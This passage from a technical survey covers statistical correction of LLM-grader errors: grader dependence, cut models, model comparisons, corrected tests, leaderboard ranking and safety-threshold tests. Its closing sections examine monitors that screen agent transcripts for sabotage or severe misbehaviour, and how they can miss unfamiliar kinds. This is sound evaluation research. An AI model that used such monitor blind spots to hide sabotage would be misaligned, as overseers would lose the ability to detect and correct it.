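The method relies on the strong assumption that the graders' errors are independent once the true label is known. If two graders each flag 20% of harmless answers, they should both flag the same harmless answer only 4% of the time, so the method treats frequent agreement on a flag as a sign that the answer is harmful. *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* defends the assumption for a genetic test and an antibody test because the two have different biological mechanisms. That defence does not apply to language models trained on much the same text.

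Suppose an evaluator runs three copies of the running example's grader and they always agree. Three perfect graders with a true rate of 30.5% would explain the data exactly as well as three identical flawed graders with a true rate of 15%. The independence assumption rules out the second explanation, which is the correct one. Partial dependence also causes serious errors. If the three graders gave independent verdicts on half the answers and one shared verdict on the rest, with the same error rates, the method would estimate a true rate of about 26%, a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.91. Grading more answers would reduce the reported uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them.

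Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly real graders' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k graders with an average error correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent votes is:

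k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, while with independent errors they would almost always have been right. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model, while independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent graders.

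Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so graders may share fewer errors on clearer questions. But on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the nine models' votes still gave only as much information as two independent votes.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without independence, a panel's verdicts can generally narrow the true rate only to a range. Some researchers model the dependence instead. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), for example, adds terms for graders that tend to give the same verdict. This is an improvement, but the result then depends on the model of shared errors being right, which is hard to check without the correct labels.

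With a few hundred human labels, the evaluator doesn't need to assume that the graders' errors are independent. The evaluator can treat the number of graders that flag an answer as a single verdict with several levels, find the rate of harm at each level in the validation set, and apply those rates to the evaluation set. If all the graders make the same mistake, people will find harmless answers among the answers that every grader flagged, and the estimated rate of harm at that level will fall.

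### When the evaluation data should not change the error rates

In a joint model, the labels affect the estimated true rate, and the unlabelled evaluation data affect the estimated error rates. This *feedback* made the joint estimate sensible when the grader flagged 33% of the answers, but it makes the estimates worse if part of the model is wrong.

In the earlier case, the labelled answers came from an older model that gave harmful answers half the time, while the new model's true rate was 15%. Suppose there were 200 labelled answers. An evaluator who fits the joint likelihood is wrongly assuming that both models have the same true rate.

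| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | New model's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model with one shared true rate | 0.78 | 0.91 | 34% |
| Error rates from the labels only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 15% |

A single true rate can fit both data sets only if the estimates of the grader's error rates change, even though people measured those rates correctly. The 2,000 unlabelled answers easily outweigh the 200 labelled ones.

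A *cut model* blocks this feedback. The evaluator first finds the posterior for sensitivity and specificity from the validation labels alone. For each of many draws from that posterior, the evaluator then estimates the true rate from the evaluation data, holding sensitivity and specificity at the drawn values. Pooling the results carries the uncertainty about the error rates into the estimate of the true rate, without letting the evaluation data alter the error rates. In this example, the cut model gives an interval from about 5% to 25%. In a 2015 paper, *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, Martyn Plummer warned that the OpenBUGS software's shortcut for cutting feedback did not reliably converge to a well-defined answer, so running the two stages separately is safer.

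Here the evaluator could also repair the joint model by giving each evaluated model its own true rate. The new model's rate could then account for almost any share of flags, and the feedback would nearly disappear. Less obvious mistakes are harder to repair. For example, an evaluator might assume that harm rises steadily with prompt length when it actually jumps at a certain length. If the grader's error rates can also vary with length, fitting the joint model may distort their estimates to compensate for the missing jump.

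Feedback is valuable when the evaluation data rule out some error rates. In Santa Clara, only 1.5% of people tested positive, so the false-positive rate could hardly have been 3%, whatever the validation studies suggested. A cut model would still draw such values, and no sensible infection rate would fit them. The MLCommons grader is a more extreme case, because its measured false-positive rate was far above both raw scores. A joint model would lower that rate to fit the data without warning the evaluator, whereas a cut model would give impossible results, which at least show that the labels and the benchmark don't match.

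A useful check is to estimate the grader's error rates from the labels alone and compare them with the estimates from the joint model. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses both kinds of model, one that describes the human readers without letting the AI's results influence the fit and another that describes the readers and the AI together. In the running example, chance would typically move the grader's estimated specificity by about 2 points. With the older model's labels it moved by 11, far too much to put down to chance.

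If people labelled a random sample of the answers under test and the statistical model of those answers is simple, the joint model is better because it makes full use of scarce labels. A cut model is safer when the labels were collected for another AI model or project, or when the evaluator doubts the statistical model of the answers. It also suits a team that uses one validation study for many evaluations, since the grader's estimated error rates on the same kind of answer shouldn't change with each new analysis.

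## Comparing two models scored by the same grader

Many evaluations compare two models to find out which is better or safer, and a grading error that affects both equally matters less in that comparison. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to compare a new model, A, with the current model, B. The grader flags 34% of A's answers to 2,000 prompts and 30.5% of B's. All 200 human labels come from B's answers, so the developer must decide whether to reuse them for A or pay for new ones.

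### When the grader makes the same errors on both models

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, one validation set can serve both. Subtracting one corrected score from the other gives:

θ̂A − θ̂B = (pA + q0 − 1)/J − (pB + q0 − 1)/J = (pA − pB)/J

Correcting for grader error widens the gap between the models from 3.5 points to 5. Specificity affects the corrected gap only through J. Error in the estimated specificity accounted for 80% of the variance of a single corrected score, but it mostly cancels in the gap because it moves both corrected scores in the same direction.

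The delta method needs two slopes. The gap changes by 1/J for each unit of change in pA − pB, and by −(θA − θB)/J for each unit of change in J. The variance is therefore:

Var(θ̂A − θ̂B) = [Var(p̂A − p̂B) + (θA − θB)² Var(Ĵ)]/J²

Var(Ĵ) is q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1, which is 0.0039 with the developer's labels. The formula multiplies Var(Ĵ) by the square of the gap between the models, so it adds little uncertainty when the models are similar. In the next table, B's true rate stays at 15%, each model has 2,000 graded answers, and the two models' scores are treated as independent.

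| A's true rate | Gap | Standard error, grader treated as fixed | Full standard error | Share of variance from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 points | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0% |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.021 | 0.022 | 4% |
| 30% | 15 points | 0.022 | 0.025 | 28% |
| 45% | 30 points | 0.022 | 0.035 | 61% |

Treating the grader as fixed makes the error bar on a 5-point gap only 2% too narrow, whereas the error bar on a single score was 2.8 times too narrow. The grader's share of the uncertainty grows with the gap. But when two models are 30 points apart, it is clear which is worse, and uncertainty about the grader affects only the estimated size of the gap.

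A developer who wants to know only whether the models differ doesn't need J. Correction divides the gap and its sampling error by the same number, so an ordinary test on the raw scores is valid. The grader's errors still make it harder to detect a real difference, because they shrink the gap and add noise. With perfect labels, a 5-point gap would be 4.2 standard errors from zero. With this grader it is 2.4, and the developer would need about three times as many answers to make up for the lost statistical power. Giving both models the same prompts and analysing the scores in pairs usually recovers some of that power.

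### When the error rates differ

Now suppose both models give harmful answers 15% of the time, but the grader's specificity is 0.75 on A's answers and 0.80 on B's, perhaps because A writes longer answers. The grader would flag 34.75% of A's answers and 30.5% of B's, a 4.25-point gap even though their true rates are equal.

Crayton gives an exact formula for this distortion, which epidemiologists have known since the 1950s. Each model's raw score is off by its wrong flags minus its misses:

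b = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

The raw gap is off by bA − bB. This difference doesn't depend on the grader's average accuracy, so a very accurate grader can still distort a comparison if its few mistakes fall mainly on one model.

Correcting both scores with B's labels makes the false gap larger. The correction assumes that the grader has shrunk a real difference, so it divides 4.25 by 0.7 and gets 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10. Fiedler derived the general expression for the bias when A's score is corrected with B's error rates:

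bias = [θA(q1A − q1B) − (1 − θA)(q0A − q0B)]/JB

Halving J to 0.35 would double the bias, so the same difference in specificity would produce a false gap of 12 points. Grading ten times as many answers would only narrow the interval around the 6.1-point gap to about 4 to 8 points.

Using B's labels in PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would then need a weight of 1/J to be unbiased, which turns it into error-rate correction. PPI++ has an advantage only when people have labelled answers from each model.

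Separate labels cost money and reduce precision somewhat. If the true rates are 15% and 20% and people label 200 answers from each model, the gap has a standard error of about 0.059 with error-rate correction and 0.032 with PPI++, compared with 0.022 when both models share B's 200 labels. But if the grader's specificity differed by only 2 points between the models, sharing would lose its advantage over PPI++. The developer can't easily rule out a difference that small, because with 200 labels per model, the estimate of the difference has a standard error of more than 4 points.

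### Why a grader might treat two models differently

Shared mistakes are one cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each provider as a grader, which marked other models' answers correct when they matched its own.

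Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Both errors make the gap between a strong model and a weak one look smaller than it is. Some graders also greatly overrated models from their own provider. Giving the grader an answer key would prevent this mistake, but many evaluations use a grader because no key exists.

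Favouritism is harder to establish because a grader might give its own answers high scores that they deserve. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore compares those scores with an independent judge's and uses a regression to allow for differences in strictness. A grader may also prefer its own wrong answers only because the questions were hard, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether it favours them more than wrong answers from another model of similar ability. The cause does not change the size of the bias in a comparison, but it does affect the remedy. Switching to a grader from another company would remove favouritism, but it might not help with questions that are hard for every grader.

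### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

Fiedler first tested these methods in simulations with a true gap of 5 points. When J was 0.05 higher for one model than the other, intervals from the shared correction missed the true gap too often even with a moderately good grader, and the intervals got worse as J fell. In another set of simulations, Fiedler kept J at 0.3 for one model and gradually raised it for the other. By the time it reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

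Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The grader read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions formed the validation set and the rest formed the evaluation set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen 2.5, treating it as an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without any.

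In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimated gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Shared error-rate correction | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Separate error-rate corrections, twice the labels | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
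| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | 0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | 0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

The raw scores and the shared correction both rank the wrong model higher, with intervals that exclude zero. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large's error rates, the bias formula gives an error of about −0.46 for the shared correction. The actual error was −0.38, a difference that could be due to chance. Favouritism can't explain the pattern, since Gemma 4, which is from the same family as Gemma 3, also underrated it.

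Separate error-rate corrections avoid the confident mistake, but their intervals are too wide to be useful. PPI++ picks the right model but overstates the gap, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. The overstatement is about the same with both graders, which suggests that Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on the labelled third of the questions. With graders this poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so any such luck would carry over into its estimates.

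The gap between two raw scores can also be accurate by accident. In law, Mistral Large's J was only 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.18 for Qwen 2.5, and both models' raw scores were far too high. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6.

### Checking whether two models can share labels

Fiedler recommends trusting a corrected comparison only after checking that J is high enough for each model and that ΔJ, the difference between their J values, is close to zero. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share labels. In biology, the interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13 with Mistral Large, so the check would have revealed the problem.

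Two models can pass these checks and still get a misleading comparison from the shared correction. In maths, the true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both graders. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the grader and by 5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals for the gap excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

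The ΔJ check is weak partly because it needs a lot of data. With 200 labels from each model in the running example, the interval for ΔJ would be about ±17 points. The check can also miss a large bias, because J adds sensitivity and specificity. If the grader were stricter with model A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75, J would be 0.7 for both models and ΔJ would be zero, but the shared correction would still be off by 7 points.

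This seems to have happened in Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower when grading Gemma 3 than when grading Qwen 2.5, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for the specificity difference clearly excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ included it. The shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points between the two models, when the true gap was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem here and in the maths result with Mistral Large, but not in the maths result with Gemma 4.

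Both checks need labeled outputs from each model, so sharing saves less labeling than intended. A developer who has those labels can often use PPI++ on each model and avoid the assumption.

Crayton compares two follow-up prompts rather than two models, but the arithmetic is the same. The automatic grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of answers in a balanced sample. Crayton then had the reference rater, Mistral Large 3, label 300 matched cases under each prompt to check whether the gap between the prompts changed.

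| Comparison | Gap from automatic grader | Gap from reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt expressing certainty, against a neutral prompt | +9.3 points | +2.3 points (−3.2 to 7.8) |
| Prompt that also insists the invented thing is real, against a neutral prompt | +11.3 points | +7.0 points (2.1 to 11.8) |
| Insistent prompt, against one that tells the model to assume the thing exists | −16.3 points | −16.7 points (−22.3 to −11.1) |

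The same grader was almost exactly right about the gap in one comparison but overstated the gap for the certainty prompt by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Correcting the second comparison with separate error rates from 48 labels per prompt gave a gap of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to establish even the direction of the gap. Labelling matched cases was much more informative, but it took 600 reference labels for each comparison. A developer with a smaller budget could label a random subset of the cases for both models and subtract the average error in the gap from the grader's estimate, which is equivalent to applying PPI to the difference.

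No correction for grader error helps if the conditions measure different things. In the table's last comparison, one prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so some of the "unsupported claims" were answers that followed the prompt.

### Why high agreement doesn't protect a comparison

Suppose two models each give a good answer half the time, and the grader makes no mistakes on one model but accepts 20% of the other's bad answers. The grader agrees with people on 95% of all answers, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is 0.90. But it scores the models at 50% and 60%. With 500 answers from each model, this false 10-point gap would look statistically significant about nine times in ten.

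Arawjo measured how often such mistakes happen by simulating comparisons with no real difference and testing the scores of biased graders. An ordinary test should find a difference in 5% of these comparisons. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. On rating scales, false positives were most common at "almost perfect" agreement. The peak for most agreement measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to normal only above 0.99.

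The likely reason is that random mistakes lower a grader's agreement with people but also make a false difference between models harder to detect. Suppose two models are equally good, their human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a grader adds 0.3 points to every score for one of them. With 200 answers from each model, an ordinary test would find a difference about 85% of the time, even though the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with people's. If the grader also made large random errors, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation would fall to 0.55 and the false-positive rate to 38%.

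### Corrected hypothesis tests

Arawjo applied PPI++ to nine standard tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and several rank tests. The rank tests needed extra work because PPI corrects averages over separate answers, but an answer's rank depends on all the other answers. For the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, Arawjo instead corrects the probability that a random answer from one group scores higher than a random answer from the other.

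Arawjo ran each of the nine tests on 2,046 simulated scenarios with no real difference between the conditions, varying the grader's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of labels. All nine kept their false-positive rates close to 5% when the labels were chosen randomly. They did worse when the labels weren't chosen randomly, although tests on paired answers were the least affected. Paired tests require people to label the same items under every condition. Arawjo validated only two of the tests, both t-tests, for yes-or-no verdicts.

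Arawjo demonstrated this with real data, using 860 pieces of writing by US students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored all of them and found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six language models and compared them with human scores for 30 random responses per topic. Agreement was 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial". An ordinary test on the models' scores nevertheless found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ. The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06.

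The corrected test found no difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which responses to label. A researcher using the corrected tests would have reported a false finding in 3.7% of these repetitions. Using only the 30 human labels per topic would have given the same rate. Adding the graders' scores improved precision by as much as increasing the number of labels per topic from 30 to about 47.

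A grader's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made an AI assistant's feedback better and shorter, but the grader preferred long answers. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, but the raw scores showed a loss of 0.08. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Agreement between the grader and the human labels was 0.83, which alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. The correction did not always reveal the gain; it changed the verdict in about 63% of 60 repetitions.

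### Ranking many models

Divekar used PPI++ to rank three versions of a shopping search engine with 100 human labels and 8,400 model grades. A live test with customers confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07%. The model grades alone could not separate the versions. A grader with a low J, which shrinks the gaps between scores, seems a more likely explanation than the one Divekar gives, a bias that raised all three scores by similar amounts. An equal shift would leave the gaps unchanged.

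With more models, chance alone will make some pairs appear to differ. Ten models form 45 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level would often produce at least one false difference. A safer method widens the intervals until there is a 95% chance that all of them are right. The evaluator then gives each model a range of possible ranks. If two of the ten models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 5. These ranges can be very wide. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had a range from 1 to 29.

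Leaderboards of this kind often use earlier votes to choose which models to show people, for instance by showing the leaders more often. The votes are then not a random sample of pairs, and ordinary PPI++ can fail badly. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair. They then add the grader's predictions and correct them with the weighted votes, as in PPI++. This method requires the site to record those probabilities and keep showing every pair at least occasionally.

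They tested the method on ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the grader judged. After a short start-up period, the simulated site chose pairs from the five leading models 90% of the time and from all ten otherwise. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps between models, for intervals meant to cover the true gap 90% of the time.

| Method | Lowest coverage |
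|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0% |
| PPI++ without weights | 0% |
| Votes alone, without weights | 40% |
| Votes alone, weighted | 88% |
| Weighted votes and grader | 88% |

Adding the grader to the weighted votes made intervals 19% narrower on average. The estimated order of the models was exactly right in 36% of trials, up from 29% with the weighted votes alone. In a separate test in which the site chose pairs to identify the best model, adding the grader raised the share of trials that established the winner from 52% to 74%. The "human" votes in these experiments came from a reward model trained to score answers as people would. Real voters are probably less predictable, so the gains could be smaller.

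A newly released model has no human votes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use older models to estimate how strongly each grader responds to a difference in human scores and how features such as length affect its verdicts. They then use the grader's verdicts on the new model to estimate the score people would give it. This is a form of shared validation, because it assumes that the grader treats the new model like the old ones once those features are taken into account. It also has the same limit on precision, since extra grader verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores of the older models. The uncertainty about how strongly the grader responds, however, matters little when two models are nearly equal.

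Some ranking methods use no human votes. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the quality of the models and the reliability of several graders together, and warns that ignoring differences between graders can make rankings "more confidently wrong" as data accumulate. But allowing for reliability does not remove a bias that the graders share. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues show why for a grader whose verdicts depend on each answer's quality plus a bonus for elaboration. Adding a point to the quality of every elaborate answer and taking a point off the bonus leaves every predicted verdict the same, so no number of comparisons can show how much of an elaborate answer's score comes from quality and how much from the bonus.

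Statistical software will still produce a "debiased" ranking, but the correction assumes that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones. When Xu and colleagues built test answers for which this was true, the correction helped five cheap graders find substantially more of the five best answers. It did not help the strongest graders, which had little bias toward elaborate answers. On two existing collections of answers, where longer answers tended to be better, it made the rankings worse. Xu and colleagues suggest either checking the correction against at least ten trusted human labels or showing the grader plain and elaborate versions of the same content, so that any difference in its verdicts must come from the presentation.

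## Testing safety thresholds and measuring rare behaviour

Before releasing a model, a developer often has to decide whether its failure rate is below a fixed limit, α. In the running example, the limit is the promised 20%, and the corrected estimate of harmful answers is 15%. Developers usually consider it worse to expose users to harm by wrongly approving a model than to delay a useful product by wrongly rejecting one. They therefore assume that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and approve the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. By the usual standard, a model exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of approval.

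### The Noisy but Valid test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test of this kind for imperfect graders. The evaluator first converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the raw score:

α′ = (1 − q0) + Jα

With a specificity of 0.8 and a J of 0.7, the grader would flag 34% of answers from a model whose true rate was exactly 20%. The evaluator then lowers that figure to allow for chance in the raw score and in the two estimated error rates:

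cut-off = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − α)²q0(1 − q0)/m0]

The factor 1.645 sets the risk of a false approval at 5%, and the terms under the square root come from the earlier variance formula, calculated at the limit. In the example the square root is 0.029, so the cut-off is 0.34 − 0.048 = 0.292, or 29.2%. The model fails the test because its raw score of 30.5% is above the cut-off.

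A developer who treated the grader's error rates as exact would get a cut-off of 32.3% and approve the model. But a developer who did this would approve a model exactly at the 20% limit about 27% of the time instead of 5%. The proper fix is to collect more labels. With the same error rates and raw score, about 430 labels instead of 200 would have been enough for approval.

### The price of not knowing the grader

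The next table shows how often four methods would approve a model whose true rate is 15%. Each method has a 5% risk of approving a model at the limit.

| Method | Chance of approval | Decision in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's error rates known exactly | 96% | Approve |
| PPI++ | 70% | Approve |
| 200 human labels alone | 55% | Approve, narrowly |
| Noisy but Valid | 33% | Don't approve |

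Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first and last rows the "oracle gap". Grading more outputs barely closes it. With unlimited graded outputs, the chance of approval would rise to 100% if the error rates were known, but only to 37% if they were estimated from the same 200 labels. The evaluator can also restrict the error rates to a plausible range, much as Shen and colleagues do. In synthetic tests by Feng and colleagues, this helped most with fewer than 50 labels, but a range that excludes the true error rates can lead the evaluator to approve unsafe models.

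The test does worse than human labels alone here because the grader isn't good enough. Feng and colleagues show that, in large samples, their test rejects fewer acceptable models than the human labels do only if:

J² > [α²q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − α)²q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

In the example, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 1.13. When the true rate is close to the limit, this becomes the condition that Lee and colleagues derived for estimation. It is very hard to meet when failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time and the limit is 2%, a grader that catches 90% of failures has to flag fewer than about 0.45% of the good answers.

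Feng and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. For Jigsaw, a set of online comments, and Hate Speech, a set of tweets, the tested models were small language models that classified the text, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. The graders were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 1,000 random draws per setting, every method kept false approvals to about 5%. When the grader was reliable, the new test approved more acceptable models than a test using human labels alone. Versions of PPI usually did better than the new test, especially with poor graders, but none did as well as the test with known error rates.

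They accept this loss of power because their test shows how each kind of grading error affects the decision. Like error-rate correction, the test works with labels from an older model or a deliberately balanced set, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

### How far the guarantee goes

Feng and colleagues describe their control of false approvals as a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem limits the risk to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, but it doesn't give the size of the remainder. With 30 harmful answers in the validation set, 1/√30 is 0.18, so the theorem alone can't show that the risk is close to 5%.

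The simulations are better evidence, but not for rare failures. The limit was 25% in the synthetic tests and as low as 1% in the tests on real data, but each model in the real-data tests had a fixed failure rate, which was 41% in one case. A model that fails that often is easy to reject at a 1% limit. A hard test would use a model whose failure rate is slightly above a very low limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures or tiny validation sets, and suggest exact binomial bounds instead.

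The 5% is also an average over possible validation sets. In one of their examples, the model's failure rate was 41% and the limit was 30%. The grader's estimated false-alarm rate was 53% on the 25 labelled tweets, but between 0% and 16% on three other samples of 25. The high estimate raised the converted limit to 67%, so the model's raw score of 44.7% passed even after the allowance for uncertainty. Grading more tweets would only have made this false approval more certain. A test that uses only human labels can also go wrong by chance. In another sample, people found only three failures in 25, so that test would have approved the same model, while the grader-based test correctly rejected it.

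Like the plain delta-method interval, the cut-off makes no allowance for a kind of mistake that doesn't appear in the validation set. When deciding whether to approve a model, overlooking false alarms does little harm, since they make the model look worse than it is. But overlooking missed failures is dangerous, and a grader that caught all ten known failures could still miss a quarter of failures in general.

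### Why rare behaviour is hardest to measure

Suppose a developer has a grader check 10,000 transcripts for sabotage, and it flags 40, or 0.4%. In validation, the grader made no false alarms on 300 harmless transcripts, but that is too few to rule out that all 40 flags are false alarms. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, enough to explain every flag, would make no false alarms in validation 30% of the time. Even a grader with a 1% rate would do so about 5% of the time, and it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 transcripts, more than the 40 actually flagged.

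The data therefore can't show that any sabotage happened, but they do limit how much there could be if the developer knows how often the grader misses it. Suppose the grader caught 27 of 30 known cases. The true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%. The upper limit assumes that all 40 flags are real and allows cautiously for chance in the flags and for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity.

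That upper limit is less reliable than it looks because the 30 known cases are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody has noticed. A random sample of 300 transcripts would contain only one or two cases of a behaviour that occurs 0.4% of the time, so developers tend to use staged examples or cases that an earlier monitor found.

As a behaviour gets rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of flags. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrest, gives a general rule for how accurate a tool must be for at least half of its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1%, the tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. At 0.1%, it must be at least 999 times as likely, so a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% or less.

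*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of violating views but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones, about half of all flags are false and the raw estimate is about 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its grading prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

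Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate but applies error-rate correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias gets close to the smallest change the team wants to detect. This rule is sensible but can be hard to apply. For a measured rate of 0.1%, showing that the false-alarm rate is below a tenth of that would take about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

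### Reviewing flagged and unflagged transcripts

Having people read the flagged transcripts takes much less work. Suppose they review all 40 and confirm 12. If the reviewers are right, the other 28 are false alarms, and at least 0.12% of these 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, whatever the grader's specificity. If the developer's limit were 0.1%, the model would already have exceeded it on this test.

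Reviewing flagged transcripts can show that a model fails but not that it passes, because nobody has read the other 9,960. To put an upper limit on the number of missed cases, people also have to read a random sample of those transcripts. The table gives the 95% upper limits if they find no sabotage in the sample.

| Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Missed cases, at most | Possible overall rate |
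|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 0.12% to 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 0.12% to 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 0.12% to 0.20% |

Finding one missed case among 1,000 would raise the limit from 28 missed cases to 45. These ranges apply only to the 10,000 transcripts, so a prediction about future use needs a further allowance for chance.

Reviewers can find missed cases faster by reading more of the transcripts that the grader rated as suspicious but didn't flag. Pinterest similarly gives content with a high risk score a better chance of being selected for grading, then weights the results to compensate. In production, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score made intervals 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. The most extreme setting gave a few results enormous weights, which made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as with the moderate setting.

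Some graders miss most of the behaviour they are meant to detect. In *Catching One in Five*, the grader's measured sensitivity was about 18% to 22%. If such a grader flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false-alarm rate.

### Low rates in published safety evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of misbehaviour by coding agents. OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 continue them in a simulated environment, and used an automated monitor to rate the severity of the results from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 0.01% of the results at severity 3 and none at severity 4.

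The card reports more validation than most. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time. OpenAI also removed individual categories of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test it on unfamiliar kinds. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. People mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could miss many new kinds of severe misbehaviour. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to catch them.

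The text gives the 0.01% without an interval or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts, but with so few transcripts, the true sensitivity on such cases could be about 80%, which would raise the rate only to 0.0125%. For unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, the true rate could easily be more than double the flagged rate. False alarms could also account for the whole 0.01%, and ruling that out by validation alone would take about 30,000 harmless transcripts. The card's conclusion that severe misbehaviour is rare looks sound for familiar kinds, since even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 0.1%, but it is less secure for unfamiliar kinds.

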